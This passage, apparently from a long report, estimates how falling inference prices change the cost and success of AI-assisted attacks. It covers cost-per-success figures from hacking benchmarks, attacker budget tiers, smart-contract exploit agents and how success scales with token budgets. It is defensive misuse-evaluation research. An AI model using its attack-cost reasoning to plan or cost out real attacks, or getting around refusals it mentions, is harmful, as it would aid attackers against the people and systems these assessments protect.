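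The decline also seems to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news story about Epoch AI's findings, gives an initial price fall of 66% a quarter and a fall of 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and just under 5-fold a year. An assessor would need to know when the two years start. If they start when a model first reaches a score, a new capability might still become 75 times cheaper in its first year. If they are calendar years, the whole market has slowed, and the price of a new capability should now be expected to fall about 5-fold a year.

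Some evidence supports the first reading. Gundlach and colleagues found the fastest declines at the highest scores, and Epoch AI's 900-fold figure is for a score that was new at the time. This makes sense because the first model to reach a score is usually a large one whose developer was trying to set a record, and smaller models built to be cheap come later. Misuse assessments of frontier models are mostly about new capabilities, so the average rate may understate how fast prices fall in the first year.

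Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu used 4,605 benchmark scores to place models on a single scale of capability, then estimated how the price per token at a given point on the scale changed between January 2025 and July 2026. The price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold. All of the decline came in 2025, and Zhu found none from January to July 2026, although the data probably miss the price cuts that OpenAI made on July 30.

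Zhu's 1.7-fold and Epoch AI's 13-fold could both be right, because Zhu's index averages over all the models on sale, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest way to reach each score. But the choice of models probably explains only part of the gap, since even the cheapest of Zhu's more capable models became only about 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year. Lower token use may explain the rest, because it cuts the cost of a task without changing the price of a token. DonanımHaber lists lower token use by newer models among the causes of the decline. That would be a reversal from 2024 and 2025, when growing token use made tasks fall in price more slowly than tokens.

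Zhu also looked for a decline in price per completed task but could not establish one. However, the test applied token counts from summer 2026 to every earlier month and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu acknowledges that the test cannot show whether Epoch AI's figure is right.

The decline in Zhu's monthly data is also uneven. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, mainly because cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data in those months. A team that planned around a smooth annual rate could see almost no change for half a year and then a sharp drop in a single month.

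### Choosing between the rates

For the security team's forecast, cost per task is a better measure than price per token because the attacker wants a finished project. It is also sensible to track the best-value models, since an attacker can pick the cheapest one that works. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 4.6-fold a year among best-value open-weight models but only 1.2-fold among all open-weight models. The higher figure somewhat overstates how fast an attacker's costs fall, because researchers can identify the cheapest model after seeing the results of a published test, while an attacker has to find out which model is cheapest for the job.

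The measured rate of decline also depends on the period studied. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis includes the first year after GPT-4's release, when very few companies sold comparable models. Demirer and colleagues found that prices across the market dropped sharply from mid-2023 to early 2024 and then leveled off, even as the models improved. Gundlach and colleagues started in April 2024 and suggest that this later start is one reason their rates are lower. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. A forecast for 2027 should therefore give less weight to the early rates. However, Epoch AI's 13-fold average, which covers a period extending into 2026, suggests that prices kept falling rapidly after that first year.

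### What an unchanged model could share

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into hardware, competition and algorithms. To remove the effect of hardware, they divided the yearly rate of decline by 1.43, the yearly improvement in what a dollar of chips can do. To isolate competition, they compared closed models with open-weight ones, which should sell close to cost. They attributed the rest to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and new model designs.

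Applied to the best-value figures in their table, this breakdown splits the 5.3-fold price decline on GPQA Diamond into factors of roughly 1.4 for hardware, 1.2 for competition and 3.2 for algorithms. For the 11.7-fold decline on AIME, the factors are roughly 1.4, 2.5 and 3.3, in the same order. The algorithmic factor is nearly the same on both tests, and almost all the difference comes from competition. The competition factor may reflect hard-to-predict price wars over particular kinds of model.

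Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that the raw decline partly reflects spending that has moved from inference to training. Developers can make a small model that costs less to run by training it for much longer than usual or by distilling a larger model into it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the fall in the fixed-capability price therefore depends on developers continuing to pay for larger training runs.

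An unchanged model can get cheaper to run through better hardware, competition and better serving software, but not through algorithmic gains that require a new model. The breakdown doesn't separate serving software from other algorithmic gains. The price of running an unchanged open-weight model could therefore fall by a factor of between 1.4 a year, if serving software contributed nothing, and 4.6 a year, if every algorithmic gain applied. The upper rate can't be sustained over any long period.

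The list prices of individual models have fallen more slowly than even the lower figure. Zhu also tracked each model's own price from month to month, mixing open and closed models, and found an average fall of only 7% a year. Demirer and colleagues found that 1.8% of closed-model prices and 5.5% of open-weight prices changed in a typical week. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. The averages therefore hide frequent price changes in a few popular open-weight models, and an assessor of such a model shouldn't rely on the 7% figure.

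### The best result costs more each year

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of the run was held constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

Defenders get some extra time when a capability is expensive at first, because attackers with small budgets must wait for the price to fall. Suppose the first model able to complete one harmful project needs $10,000 of inference, and a year later the first model able to complete a harder project needs $100,000. If both costs fall 10-fold a year, an attacker with $1,000 can afford the first project one year after the first model appears, and the harder project two years after the second model appears. But the wait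 can be very short. On AIME, the inference cost of reaching the same score fell from $1.00 to about $0.10 in some three months.

### From test scores to attacks

None of these studies gives a separate trend for hacking or biological weapons work. The argument for applying their rates to these areas is that models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. Zhu found a median rank correlation of about 0.8 between pairs of the ten benchmarks that underpin the capability scale. GPQA Diamond includes biology and chemistry questions, and much of hacking is writing and running code.

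But similar rankings don't guarantee similar rates of decline. Zhu found signs in six of the ten benchmarks that newer models may have trained on the questions. Removing those six left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it lowered the estimated decline from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and the interval then included no decline. If cheap new models were trained on the questions, the price of passing the test has fallen faster than the price of the ability. An attacker needs the ability itself, because the target is unlikely to be in any model's training data.

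Customers' behaviour also suggests that equal scores don't mean equal usefulness. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were nearly 90% cheaper than closed models with the same combined score, yet accounted for less than 30% of use at the end of 2025. Concerns about privacy or support could explain some of this, and an attacker might not share them. The tests may also miss something that matters in real work.

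The coding benchmarks are the closest to hacking because the model can run its code and see whether it worked. They suggest that prices have fallen but leave the rate uncertain. The estimated decline is about 64-fold a year on WeirdML and 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, where the interval includes zero progress.

A whole attack will usually get cheaper more slowly than its easiest parts. Suppose a project needs $1,000 of inference, with $600 spent on steps whose price falls 30-fold in a year and $400 on steps whose price only halves. A year later the project costs $220 ($20 plus $200), about a 4.5-fold fall. Using a cheap model for the easy steps and a better one for the hard steps doesn't avoid this, because the hard steps soon make up most of the bill.

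Cost-of-pass also assumes that someone can tell which of several attempts is correct, which is usually easier for a hacker than for someone following a model's laboratory instructions.

The cheapest model with a given dangerous capability may also be the hardest to control. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year. An attacker who runs such a model at home pays for electricity, and no provider monitors how they use it.

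An assessor could measure the decline by keeping a private set of hacking tasks and running each promising cheap model on it. If the best model cost $50 per attempt and succeeded 20% of the time, each success would cost $250 on average. If a model released a year later cost $10 per attempt and succeeded 40% of the time, each success would cost $25, a 10-fold fall in a year for those tasks. Until someone has measured the decline for the relevant task, 10-fold a year is a reasonable working figure for steps that resemble coding. The assessor should also check whether the conclusion changes at 2-fold and 30-fold a year.

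### What each estimate can be used for

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Annual decline factor | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token at a set score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900; 40 for GPT-4's science score | Fast case for a newly reached score |
| Demirer and colleagues | Lowest input price in GPT-4's class | Two years from 2023 | About 32 | Check on the early per-token decline |
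| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a set score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10; 1.7 to 31 by score band | Central range for similar tasks |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost of one correct answer | Not directly comparable | 3.23 and 24.5 | Tasks where the attacker can recognise success |
| WeirdML | Cost per coding task at a set score | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | About 64 | Fast case for short coding tasks with feedback |
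| Roodman | Lowest cost per task at a set score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 | Central figure that includes recent models |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Typical price per token at a set capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 | Slow case, and a check on market-wide claims |
| Zhu, same models over time | Each model's own price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.07 | Extra tokens of a typical unchanged model |

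## How much an attacker would spend, and whether that sum stays fixed

An assessor can use the rate of price decline to calculate how many more tokens a budget will buy, but still has to choose the budget. Published figures for attackers range from about a dollar to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because some cover a single attempt, while others cover a single success, a whole campaign, or everything the attacker owns.

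An experiment on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, shows how far apart these sums can be. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working on a fellowship project at Anthropic, ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 once against each of 2,849 recent contracts. They used a simulator, so nobody lost money. One attempt cost $1.22 on average, and the whole campaign cost $3,476. The agent found two exploitable flaws, so each success cost an average of $1,738.

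An attacker with a few thousand dollars could pay for that campaign. At the other extreme, North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations, according to a report by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting AI models from theft. That money has to cover staff, equipment and many separate operations.

The attacker budget is the most an attacker would spend on inference for one campaign. An assessor who set it at $1.22 would be assuming that the attacker gives up after one try, while $800 million would imply that a country commits its whole cyber programme to a single goal.

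### The cost of one success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies cost-of-pass to attacks. It proposes that testers report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts at $1 each costs $100 per success. Many attackers can afford that, even though a 1% success rate looks like a lack of ability.

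The $100 is an average, so an attacker who has exactly that much may still fail. If attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success, and the attacker would need about $300 for a 95% chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, so even $300 may be far too little.

Irregular gives two measured cases. On a task involving a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On a task involving moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Those rates are consistent with one success in 59 runs and one in 24, so the true cost per success could easily be several times higher or lower.

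The successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15 on average, but an attacker can't know in advance which runs will succeed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case, in which Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Anthropic had paid just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which also turned up several dozen other findings.

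Easier tasks cost much less. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 hacking exercises from public competitions, and most models cost between $1 and $4 per solved exercise. GPT-5.5 solved 94% at $1.16 each, and the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86% at $1.45 each. Almost any attacker can already afford that, so a further price cut would matter only to someone who wanted many successes.

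In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, $0.42, but solved only 9% of the exercises. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, and a refusal costs very little. An attacker could not have solved the other 91% for $0.42 each, or perhaps at any price, without first getting around the refusals. An average over many tasks can hide this, so assessments need to report the success rate with the cost.

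The cost of a success also depends on how soon the attacker abandons a failing attempt. AISI and Irregular found that on hard tasks this cost first falls and then rises as the cap on each attempt goes up. Few attempts get far enough to succeed under a low cap, while a high cap leaves the attacker paying for long attempts that went wrong early. When Kassianik and colleagues recalculated DeepSeek's results with a cap of $0.80 per attempt instead of $2.10, the cost per solved exercise fell from $1.45 to $1.03, but the model solved about four fewer exercises. Each additional exercise solved under the higher cap had cost about $4.60. An attacker with many interchangeable targets would choose the lower cap, while one who needed to break into a particular system might have to pay for the higher one.

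### The sums assessors have in mind

Brown says safety tests typically have budgets under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. That is a 100,000-fold gap, though Brown doesn't specify in the slides whether the $100 covers one attempt, one task or a whole evaluation. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, five attempts at one task cost about $50. If a state spent $10 million on that task, the gap would be about 200,000-fold, so Brown's figure is about right, if anything slightly too small.

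*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reaches a similar view without dollar figures, arguing that testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state's resources and expertise.

Developers rarely name a sum either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' safety policies. The only dollar figure among them comes from Magic, an AI coding company, whose 2024 policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies refer to "well-resourced" or "moderately resourced" groups without defining those terms.

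Two published sets of tiers give amounts. RAND sorts cyber operations into five levels, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) later used to model attacks. The budget for one operation is up to $1,000 for an amateur, $10,000 for a lone professional, $1 million for a criminal syndicate, and $1 billion for a leading state's top-priority operation.

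Zhang instead started from what real attackers had spent. The table gives Zhang's tiers in 2026 dollars. The last column shows how many $10 runs an attacker could buy by spending the maximum for each tier entirely on inference.

| Money available | An operation in this tier | $10 runs at the top of the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP, 2010 (about $75) | 100 |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted train bombing in Germany, 2006 | 5,000 |
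| $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | 100,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti group | 1 million |
| Over $10 million | Sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (about $69 million) | No upper limit |

Zhang drew on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe from 1994 to 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The plots are useful evidence of what small groups spend, but only weak evidence of an inference budget, because the plotters were paying for physical attacks and some could perhaps have raised more if needed. Both sets of tiers also cover the whole operation, so the money left for tokens would usually be smaller.

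The price of alternatives also suggests how much an attacker would spend on a model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that information about one zero-day, a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. The estimate comes from Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp and would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for it. An attacker who can buy a suitable flaw for $100,000 has little reason to spend more than that on using a model to find one.

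The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000, much less than those prices. But the flaw it found lets an attacker crash a machine, not take control of it, so the flaw might sell for much less than the ones Canal had in mind.

### Whether the attacker keeps spending the same

In the argument for looking ahead, the attacker budget stays fixed while the price of tokens falls. Suppose the price falls by a factor of m and the attacker buys m^ε times as many tokens, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The attacker's spending then changes by a factor of m^(ε − 1), so it stays fixed only if ε is 1. After a fivefold price cut, an attacker with ε = 0.5 buys 2.2 times as many tokens and spends 55% less, while one with ε = 1.5 buys 11 times as many and spends 2.2 times as much. Nobody appears to have measured ε for attackers, but their motives give some idea of it.

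Falling prices give attackers who want money a reason to spend more. In the smart-contract experiment, the average exploit brought in $1,847 and cost $1,738 to find, a profit of $109. If tokens had cost half as much, the profit would have been $978, about nine times higher. Cheaper tokens would also have made less valuable targets worth trying. The researchers searched only contracts with at least $1,000 available to trade, which cut the number from 23,500 to 2,849. Searching all 23,500 at $1.22 each would cost about $28,700, but at a tenth of the price it would cost less than the original search. Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to deploy more agents as costs fall.

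This growth has limits. The $109 profit came from only two finds, and the campaign would have lost money without the one worth about $2,500. Rivals are also searching for the same flaws. Four days after the agent found the less valuable flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. If cheap tokens bring in more attackers, each may find less to steal.

An attacker with a single goal, by contrast, has no reason to keep paying after a success. With the model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts at $1 each, an attacker who will spend up to $100 has a 63% chance of success and spends $63 on average, because spending stops if an attempt succeeds early. If the price halves, the chance of success rises to 87% and average spending falls to $43. A drop in such attackers' spending would therefore not mean they had become less dangerous. The fixed $100 is still the right input,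 because it is the most the attacker would pay, not the amount actually spent.

A lower price can also change how many people attempt an attack. Murray and colleagues model the harm from a type of attack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Cheaper tokens could raise the first two even if nobody's budget changed, and an assessment based on one attacker with one budget leaves this out. The numbers of attackers and attempts are also hard to predict. When nine security experts estimated how much AI would raise each factor, they disagreed much more about these two than about the chance of success.

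### Attackers who do not pay the list price

A dollar budget converts directly into tokens only for an attacker who pays the provider's published rate. Someone using a stolen account pays nothing, so usage limits and the time before the owner notices matter more than money. A price cut would still let them use more tokens before triggering any alert set at a dollar amount. Someone on a flat-rate subscription, such as the $20 and $100 monthly plans for Anthropic's Claude that Zhang lists, gets more tokens only if the provider raises the plan's usage limits.

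An attacker who steals a model's parameters pays only for computing. In 2024, RAND estimated this cost at under $5 per million tokens, when GPT-4's list price was $37.50 for the usual mix of input and output tokens. The attacker's cost depends on the cost of chips rather than the provider's price cuts, as it does with a privately run open-weight model.

An attacker's skill also affects the cost per success. Irregular notes that an attacker with better tools may pay less per success than the testers did, while an amateur who can't reproduce the testers' set-up may pay more. It therefore suggests adding a buffer to measured costs. The buffer should be in the assessment from release day, because it doesn't depend on falling prices.

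### When tokens are a small part of the bill

In biology, inference may be a minor expense. Suppose a weapons project needs $200,000 of laboratory space, equipment and materials, and $10,000 of inference. If inference prices fall by 90%, the total drops from $210,000 to $201,000, or about 4%. A group with $205,000 could now afford the project, but a group with $150,000 still couldn't, even if inference were free.

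Money may not be the main obstacle. Zhang cites research finding that past weapons programmes depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A model might supply some of it by helping to diagnose failed experiments. But the attacker still has to carry out the next experiment and wait for the result, and cheaper tokens do little to speed that up.

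In hacking, the model can do much more of the work itself. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. When a model can replace specialists, an attacker may move money from wages to inference. A gang might plan to spend $45,000 on people and $5,000 on inference. If the model could do half of the people's work, the gang could spend up to $27,500 on inference, 5.5 times as much, even if inference prices didn't fall.

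The cost of inference is therefore most likely to be the binding limit for criminals who have little money, attack many software targets, can retry cheaply and can use a model that doesn't refuse. Irregular says cost per success matters most for this kind of attacker. The same limit applies to a person with $1,000 and one software target, if a success costs near or above $1,000. A severalfold fall in price could make an attack affordable for either. It would make much less difference to a would-be bioterrorist without a laboratory, or to anyone whose chosen model refuses to help.

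A state attacking one well-defended system usually needs a high chance of success in a few tries, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders or cause a political crisis. More tokens therefore help only if they make each try better. States also reuse tools and access they have already paid for, and RAND warns that this makes the extra cost of one more attack far lower than the full cost of developing it.

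Price declines are also small compared with what a state can already spend. Even if prices fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's average for a fixed capability, it would take about four and a half years for $100 to buy what $10 million buys today. An assessor worried about states should therefore assume a budget in the millions on release day and treat later price cuts as a minor correction.

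## What extra tokens buy

Cheaper tokens help an attacker succeed only if using more tokens raises the chance of success. That depends on how steeply the model's capability rises with spending near the attacker's budget. If $1,000 already buys all the tokens the attacker can usefully use, a tenfold price cut saves money but doesn't make the attack more likely to succeed.

### Three shapes of curve

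Researchers usually plot capability curves with tokens on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplies the token budget by the same number. Three curve shapes are common.

The success rate can plateau, meaning that tokens beyond some budget no longer raise it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the accuracy of two open-weight reasoning models on competition mathematics peaked at about 12,000 tokens per problem and fell when they reasoned for longer.

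With a steady gain, each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points:

s(x) = a + b · log₂(x)

Here x is the number of tokens, a sets the starting level and b is the gain per doubling. If b is 5 percentage points, using five times as many tokens adds about 12 points, and using ten times as many adds about 17. The line must eventually flatten because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

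On some tasks, a model almost never succeeds until its token budget covers the whole task, and then it often does. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have recorded zero successes. Counting completed steps would have given the tester some warning.

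A steady rise in average success across many tasks can come largely from sudden jumps on individual tasks at high budgets. AISI found that in hacking and software engineering, the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. Each larger budget therefore puts more tasks within reach, and the average rises smoothly. For an attacker with one target, the chance of success may stay flat up to $900 and rise steeply just above that. The average is a better guide for an attacker who can choose among many targets.

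### Hacking tests with larger budgets

The evidence for a steady gain comes mainly from hacking tests. In work published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. They set far higher limits than usual, with 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 agent steps at Irregular. A run that long produces more text than a model can handle at once, so both used software that condenses the earlier text.

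Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models levelled off sooner, while recent ones benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding agent software.

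AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens added the same amount, the success rate would rise by a little over 5 percentage points per doubling. A fivefold price cut would then let an attacker who could afford 2 million tokens buy 10 million, raising the success rate from 5% to about 17%.

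AISI also expresses the gain as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert, using timed experts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgement for the rest. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In July, AISI reported that raising the cap from its usual 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

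A 20-fold increase in tokens therefore made the achievable tasks about seven times as long, or roughly 1.6 times as long per doubling. A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research found a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at 50% reliability rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens, or about 1.7 times per doubling. The studies used different tasks and reliability levels, so the agreement is only loose.

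The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks. AISI also said then that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

Cheaper tokens could not raise some models' success rates on the long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. In simulated network attacks with up to 100 million tokens, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a harder network in three of ten, and AISI thought performance would probably keep improving with a larger budget. Those networks had no active defenders, and the agent already had access at the start.

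The benefit from extra tokens has also grown with each generation. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI found that the horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An assessor who used an older model's curve to assess a new one would probably underestimate the effect of a price cut.

### Seven benchmarks compared

Results outside hacking are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten runs at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. It could keep submitting answers during a run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was correct. The study also included existing AISI data for two hacking benchmarks.

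The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the top of its usual range. The last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that share the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
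| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The small gains in software partly reflect the high starting budgets. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Extra tokens can therefore improve results a lot for an attacker with little money but hardly at all for a state. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

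McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as level if ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point at the rate seen over the last doubling. By that rule, all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because the attack was too hard for it, and so had Mythos Preview, apparently because it had already completed most of the steps, so an assessor needs to know how high a model's curve levelled off as well as whether it did.

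HealthBench was the clear exception, with all six models' scores levelling off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the set-up may have been poorly suited to it, the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the automated grading may have had no room for higher scores.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

An attacker can use extra tokens to extend one attempt, so the agent can build on what it has learned, or to start several new ones, so a bad early decision in one doesn't carry over to the others. In HealthBench, for example, longer runs added almost nothing, but ten separate runs raised the share of conversations with a good answer from 50% to 78%.

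An attacker might not get that benefit, because the 78% counts a conversation as a success if any of the ten answers was good. The attacker would still have to identify the good answer, which is harder with medical or laboratory advice than with a working exploit.

Separate runs also have to be long enough to make progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten runs began to outperform a single run at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when it was split. Treating a larger budget as more attempts of the same length may therefore understate what a recent model could do with it.

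In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen open-ended problems, such as writing faster code or packing shapes tightly, and tracked the best solution found so far. They compared solutions on the Elo scale, which turns win rates into ratings, as in chess.

Suppose one group contains n independent attempts at a task and another contains m, all equally likely to turn out well. The best attempt is in the first group with probability n/(n + m), which corresponds to a lead of 400 · log₁₀(n/m) Elo points. A group with ten times as many attempts therefore has a 400-point lead, whatever the task.

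The agents often beat that rate at small budgets, when they could still learn from their own earlier work. By the largest budgets, every agent's average across all the problems had fallen below it, so a fresh start was the better use of tokens. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues found that three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which means a better result about 82% of the time. The three sessions beat ten short ones by 355 points. These scores rank solutions and don't measure the chance of success, but they suggest that a skilled attacker could get more from a budget than a tester who always uses one long run.

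Testers can record a curve from successive points in one long run or from separate runs with different token limits, and the choice can also affect the curve's shape. METR notes that the two methods agree only if the agent works the same way whatever budget it is told it has. An agent told it has 1 million tokens may try a quicker plan than one told it has 50 million, so the early part of a long run can understate what an attacker with a small budget would achieve.

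### Whether MIRI's plateau contradicts AISI's steady gain

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for a fellowship run by MIRI's governance team, found that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period studied. One might read this as showing that models generally stop improving at a modest budget. If they did, the case for allowing for future price cuts would be weaker.

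The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A steady gain per doubling already means diminishing returns, because each doubling costs twice as much as the last for the same gain. The findings do differ on whether the gains eventually stop, and the methods matter for that question.

Ruiloba Portilla used published results on four benchmarks of science questions, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and reasoning over long documents, sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. The resulting line connects scores from different models, whereas AISI tested the same model as its budget grew. If the models that use the most tokens aren't the best ones, the line will flatten or fall even if every model on it would improve with more tokens.

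On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a chip-design benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. The model that used more tokens scored lower, but comparing two different models doesn't show that extra tokens hurt either one.

The budgets were also very different. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts are for a whole benchmark run. One comparison involved 1.6 million tokens on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, or about 8,000 tokens per question at most. AISI allowed 50 million for a single hacking task. Ruiloba Portilla also left repeated attempts out of the analysis and names them as a subject for further study.

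Where the studies overlap, they largely agree. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that five of six models' scores leveled off before 5 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found that the budget at which scores peaked grew over time on most of the benchmarks, and AISI likewise found that newer models could use more tokens. The plateau is good evidence about exam questions answered in one go, but it doesn't imply that a hacking agent would stop improving at the same point.

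### Why checking matters more in hacking than in biology

An agent that can test its work can use extra tokens to correct its mistakes. It writes a program, runs it, reads the error and changes the program, so each attempt starts with more information than the last. If a model can't test anything, it may already have the right answer but no way to confirm it, or it may use the extra tokens to justify a wrong one.

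*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared these situations on 15 hard programming tasks with one model, Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while an agent that revised its work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent answers solved 78% and the agent solved 93%. At 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback solved about 98% or more, while reasoning alone and independent answers had levelled off well below that.

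Feedback can help outside programming too. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. The questions were the same, so the difference came from the feedback.

Hackers can often get such feedback for free by installing a copy of the target's software and trying an exploit until it works, without the owner noticing. These tests are less informative when they can't copy the target or when its defenders react.

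Biological misuse involves several kinds of work, and so do tests of it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, assessed GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026. Some of its tests were questions about virology and about what had gone wrong in an experiment. In others, an agent used software tools to try to design DNA sequences or program a laboratory robot.

Extra tokens probably help least with factual questions that a model must answer from memory. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on such questions, without access to outside sources, and more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. A model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned, but it could look the fact up if it had a search tool, so the result doesn't apply to every attacker.

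The benefit of extra tokens is less clear in computer-based biology. *PhageBench* (2026) asked models about the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Reasoning before answering helped most of the models, but it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score at predicting which bacteria a virus infects. Extra tokens may help a good deal when software can check a design, because the task is then more like programming. Physical experiments give the most relevant feedback, but they are slow.

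An assessor might therefore give full weight to price cuts when assessing hacking and the computational steps of a biological project, and much less weight when assessing advice and laboratory work. This is an inference from related tasks. SecureBio reported scores at only one reasoning setting, and HealthBench tests medical advice, not weapons work. A few runs of the biological tests at 1, 10 and 100 times the usual budget would be better evidence than any of these comparisons.

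### Why a newer model is not just a cheaper old one

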